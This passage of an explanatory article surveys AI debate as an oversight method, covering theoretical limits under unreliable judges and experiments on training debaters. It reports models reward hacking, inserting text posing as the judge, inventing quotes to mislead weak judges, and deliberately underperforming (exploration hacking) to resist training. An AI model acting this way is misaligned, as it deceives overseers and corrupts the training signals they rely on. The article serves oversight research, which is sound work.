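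Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably not leave Bob agreeing forever, since he would get more reward as soon as he tried disagreeing. The example is more useful as a warning about what could happen if Bob never tries disagreeing, or stops trying because Alice usually has a good argument.

The paper also compares competing debaters with debaters who cooperate to learn the right answers. In one example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds. This happens because Alice keeps guessing on an easy question even after the judge has revealed the answer. She has no reason to remember it, since harder questions determine her worst case. If she remembered it, she would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake on that question. So the example shows that minimising worst-case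 regret is too weak a criterion, and it is not strong evidence against competition. Cooperation is also harder to reward, because the developer would have to count mistakes that nobody can see.

The results on unreliable judges are more worrying for practice. In one example, the judge gives the right answer for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of all verdicts are wrong regardless of the arguments, the chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then contain no information, so every strategy is wrong half the time.

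Suppose the best learner makes d mistakes with a reliable judge. If an adversary can corrupt k of the judge's verdicts, then for some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In the construction that proves this, with d = 10 and k = 100, an adversary can cause about 1,000 wrong answers in 4,000 rounds by corrupting 100 verdicts. A judge who is wrong 2.5 per cent of the time can therefore produce debaters who are wrong 25 per cent of the time. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from occasional errors, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of those errors. These are worst cases, but they show that a developer cannot assume a trained debater will be about as reliable as its judge.

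### Weak rewards and untried moves

Even with a good judge, a dishonest debater may lose so rarely that training hardly discourages lying. In the sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues, with a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob catches a lie in at least one run out of 64. If he catches exactly that many and the judge makes mistakes in 2 per cent of runs, an honest Alice wins 98 per cent of the time and a liar 96.5 per cent. This difference reaches twice its statistical error only after nearly a thousand runs of each kind. Any other advantage of lying, such as answering without doing the work, could easily outweigh a penalty this small. The developer can enlarge the penalty by giving Alice nothing if she loses any of several runs, but this works only if the judge's error rate is well below the rate at which Bob catches lies.

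Training also cannot reinforce a move that the model never makes. Suppose Alice finds an honest winning argument once in 10,000 attempts, and the developer samples 64 attempts per question. She would then find one for only about 0.6 per cent of questions. On the others, she might learn from the best of her bad arguments, which could be persuasive but false. The theorems compare strategies but do not cover how a learner finds them.

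A model might also avoid good moves on purpose, to stop training from changing its behaviour. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied it in debate by trying to build models that persistently underperformed on some topics but not others.

Competition helps against exploration hacking only if one of the debaters makes the better move. If Alice holds back, Bob can get more reward by attacking her, and training will reinforce his attack. But in self-play, the same model plays both sides and the total reward is fixed, so the model loses nothing overall by holding back in both roles. An operator can break this pattern by sometimes using a separately trained opponent, or by adding strong arguments written by people.

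### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The early experiments with language-model debaters tested a much simpler setup, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge does not. They argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotes from it. In consultancy, the method used for comparison, one expert argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

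Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) then got positive results with language models arguing both sides, and judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) reported more mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

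Researchers also began to train debaters on stories hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that self-play made judges more accurate. Anthropic's earlier attempt, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not significantly improved accuracy. The 2024 study rewarded debaters for winning from an assigned side, which was wrong half the time, so it did not test whether training makes a model choose the right side.

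These experiments test whether opponents bring out the evidence a judge needs. A certified quote works like a line of Alice's transcript, since the judge can trust that it is genuine without reading the rest. However, the honest debater only has to read a short story, which takes a language model very little computation. The experiments do not test whether an honest debater with limited compute can win on a hard problem, or whether a liar can hide a flaw that neither side can find. Good results on hidden stories are therefore no evidence that doubly-efficient debate achieves its main aim.

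### When the judge is simply weaker

More recent experiments let the judge see the evidence but use debaters who are better at the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Alice proposed a solution, Bob said whether he agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison, Alice argued for her solution without a critic. The researchers did not train any of the models for this task. They measured the judge with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions:

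| Debaters and judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
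| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. This is the more important error to reduce in training, because it rewards the model for bad reasoning.

The gap in solving ability does not explain the pattern, since the critic made no difference in the last row, where the gap was larger than in the first. Debate helped when Bob was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked Bob's objection. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain. Those judges checked far less of the work themselves once they had a critic, and treated the objection as a witness's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test both conditions before training.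 *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update with added maths problems, reports that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Every protocol assumes that the judge can settle the one point Bob disputes, and this experiment tests that assumption. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which supports the transcript protocol's use of a single exchange.

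*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the technology.

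Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When judges instead answered a related question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The paper presents this as a benefit that carries over to new questions, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Weighted voting by groups of judges produced the highest accuracy, 65.3 per cent.

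The experiment tests whether people's verdicts favour the true side, as completeness and soundness require. The average of 57.6 per cent is above one half, but repeating debates makes the verdict reliable only if the rate is above one half for each question.

AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers did not assign them beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A developer who replaces human judges with a model therefore needs to test that specific model.

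### Training the debaters

The most informative test of training so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high rewards without doing the task properly. Their debaters shared the weights of one model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition-style maths problems. The researchers knew the answers but did not use them to reward the debaters in these runs. Each debate went as follows:

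1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

Each debater's private reasoning was hidden from the other debater and the judge. The debaters shared weights, and training updated these weights using debates from both roles. The judge stayed the same throughout.

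For comparison, they trained a model whose solutions the judge rated without hearing from Bob, and another that earned rewards for matching the known answers:

| Source of rewards | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. More importantly, with Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, whereas without him accuracy fell after the peak while rewards kept rising. A method that stays near its peak is much more useful where nobody knows the answers, because a developer then cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

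When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments posing as the judge or an opponent. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, asking Alice for numbered steps, or adding an untrained critic did not help. The failure of the untrained critic suggests that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

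The experiment supports, in one setting, the claim that rewarding wins makes the proposer give right answers. But the judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems unaided, and the debaters started slightly below that level. The gap between judge and debaters was therefore small compared with the gap between a person and a system that far surpasses them. The researchers compared only four runs of debate with three runs without Bob. They acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

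Training did not make Bob honest. He was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but he got no reward for agreeing, so by the end he rarely did. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training by debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

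With a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and a 50-word limit on its reply, Bob regularly invented quotes from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question. The judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and brought her own accuracy almost to the level seen with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had not helped with untrained debaters, but they seem to help more once Bob has learned to bluff.

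The transcript protocol would stop many of these bluffs, because software can show the judge the disputed line and Bob cannot misquote it. He could still pick a correct line that the judge is likely to misread. Experimenters could have software show the disputed line without adopting the rest of the theory.

In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training still brought her to about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model might not give up a dishonest goal of its own as easily as an instruction.

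They also trained Bob separately, using correct answers, and he learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. This goes against the assumption that an honest debater who knows the truth can show it to the judge. The rules may partly explain the result, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. By contrast, a single faulty step settles the debate in the transcript protocol.

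Other trials with optimised debaters were less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model on easier maths problems. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob increasingly exploited the judge with false criticisms. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to gain from better mathematics. Gould and colleagues (2026) generated several candidate arguments and kept the best, without training the debaters. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little, so an improving opponent helped much less than in the Google DeepMind experiment. This may be because choosing among finished candidates is a much weaker form of optimisation than changing a model's weights.

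DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has one model critique mathematical proofs and another check the critique. This addresses the problem of Bob inventing flaws, because a false criticism can fail the check. The approach relies on one criticism being easier to check than a whole proof. It is not a debate in the sense of the theorems, because the checker is not an opponent that gains by defending the proof.

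Guan and Hou's unsuccessful trial comes closest to testing the recursive theory. They present it as the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They used long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The failure counts against the hope that ordinary training will find the Bob whose existence the theorem guarantees, but one failure with small models does not refute the theorem itself, which is about equilibria.

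### What the experiments leave untested

The newer experiments have largely stopped hiding evidence, but they still do not isolate the effect of computing power. In the Google DeepMind experiment, both debaters have the same weights and similar room for private reasoning. Wells and colleagues limited private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), but did so to make easy problems harder for their model. By contrast, the definition of doubly-efficient debate requires an honest debater with limited compute to beat a liar with any amount.

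A direct test would vary the two debaters' token budgets separately. Researchers could run the transcript protocol on problems with a known checking procedure and give the honest debater just enough tokens to carry out that procedure. The liar would get the same number, then ten times as many, then a hundred times as many. If the theory applies, the honest debater should win equally often at all three budgets. A fall in its win rate would mean that the liar had used the extra compute to find weaknesses in the judge or in the honest model. Running the same problems with recursive debate would show how much the full transcript contributes.

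Researchers need separate test problems to study obfuscated arguments. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving said that UK AISI hoped to build more such datasets and run more experiments with people. Barnes asked for well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. Most results so far fail to meet her standard, including the 57.6 per cent for individual human judges.

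### Running a training experiment

An appendix to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* advises experimenters to give the debaters different roles, to ask for explicit probabilities and to train Bob more often than Alice. Combined with the properties that Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest testing, this leads to the following procedure:

1. Choose tasks with known answers and keep the answers out of the rewards. Use them only to measure accuracy.
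2. Have Alice propose a solution and defend it with evidence. Have Bob look for flaws and judge how plausible her evidence is.
3. Ask Bob for the probability that each of her claims is true. If he does not state reliable probabilities, ask him the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model assigns to the word "true".
4. Put the same questions to Alice and compare her probabilities with his. Large differences show where one of them knows something that the other does not.
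5. Let Alice choose which claim to pursue, and reward her, as in prover-estimator debate, for predicting the direction of Bob's errors.
6. After each update to Alice, hold her fixed and update Bob several times before changing her again.

The last step follows from the Stackelberg equilibrium in the theory, where Bob responds to a strategy that Alice has already fixed. If Bob lags behind, Alice is rewarded for lies that a better opponent would have caught. The Google DeepMind experiment did not follow this advice, since it updated both roles together in one set of weights. Separate weights would make the step possible but would take twice the memory.

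During training, several measurements can show that something is going wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward rises while her accuracy on known answers falls | She is exploiting the judge | Add a critic or rebuttal, or use a stronger judge |
| Bob wins almost every debate, including those where Alice is right | He is exploiting the judge | Limit his words and have software check his quotes |
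| The judge's assessments become shorter and repeat a debater's wording | The judge has stopped checking | Ask it to settle one specific step |
| A Bob given extra training against a fixed Alice lowers her score sharply | Bob was not close to his best response | Give him more updates per update to Alice |
| New versions lose to old ones that they should have surpassed | Training is going in circles | Add old versions as opponents |
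| A model does much better on a topic after training on correct answers | It was not trying its best moves, or the judge could not recognise them | Add examples of strong arguments and test the judge on them |

Kenton and colleagues checked whether training was going in circles by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training. Alice improved for roughly the first 40 per cent of training and Bob for the first 25 per cent, with no clear cycling afterwards. A stable win rate in self-play would not have shown this, because it can stay the same while both sides improve or deteriorate together.

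Most of these checks need known answers, but the tasks that most need oversight don't have them. A developer can mix in some problems with known answers and check the results on those, but a debater that recognizes these problems may behave differently on the rest. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau argued that models will continue to transfer much of what they learn on checkable problems to less precise questions. He thought the practical value of debate depends on how much work it takes to make this transfer more reliable. The Google DeepMind results cannot show this, because they measure accuracy only in mathematics.
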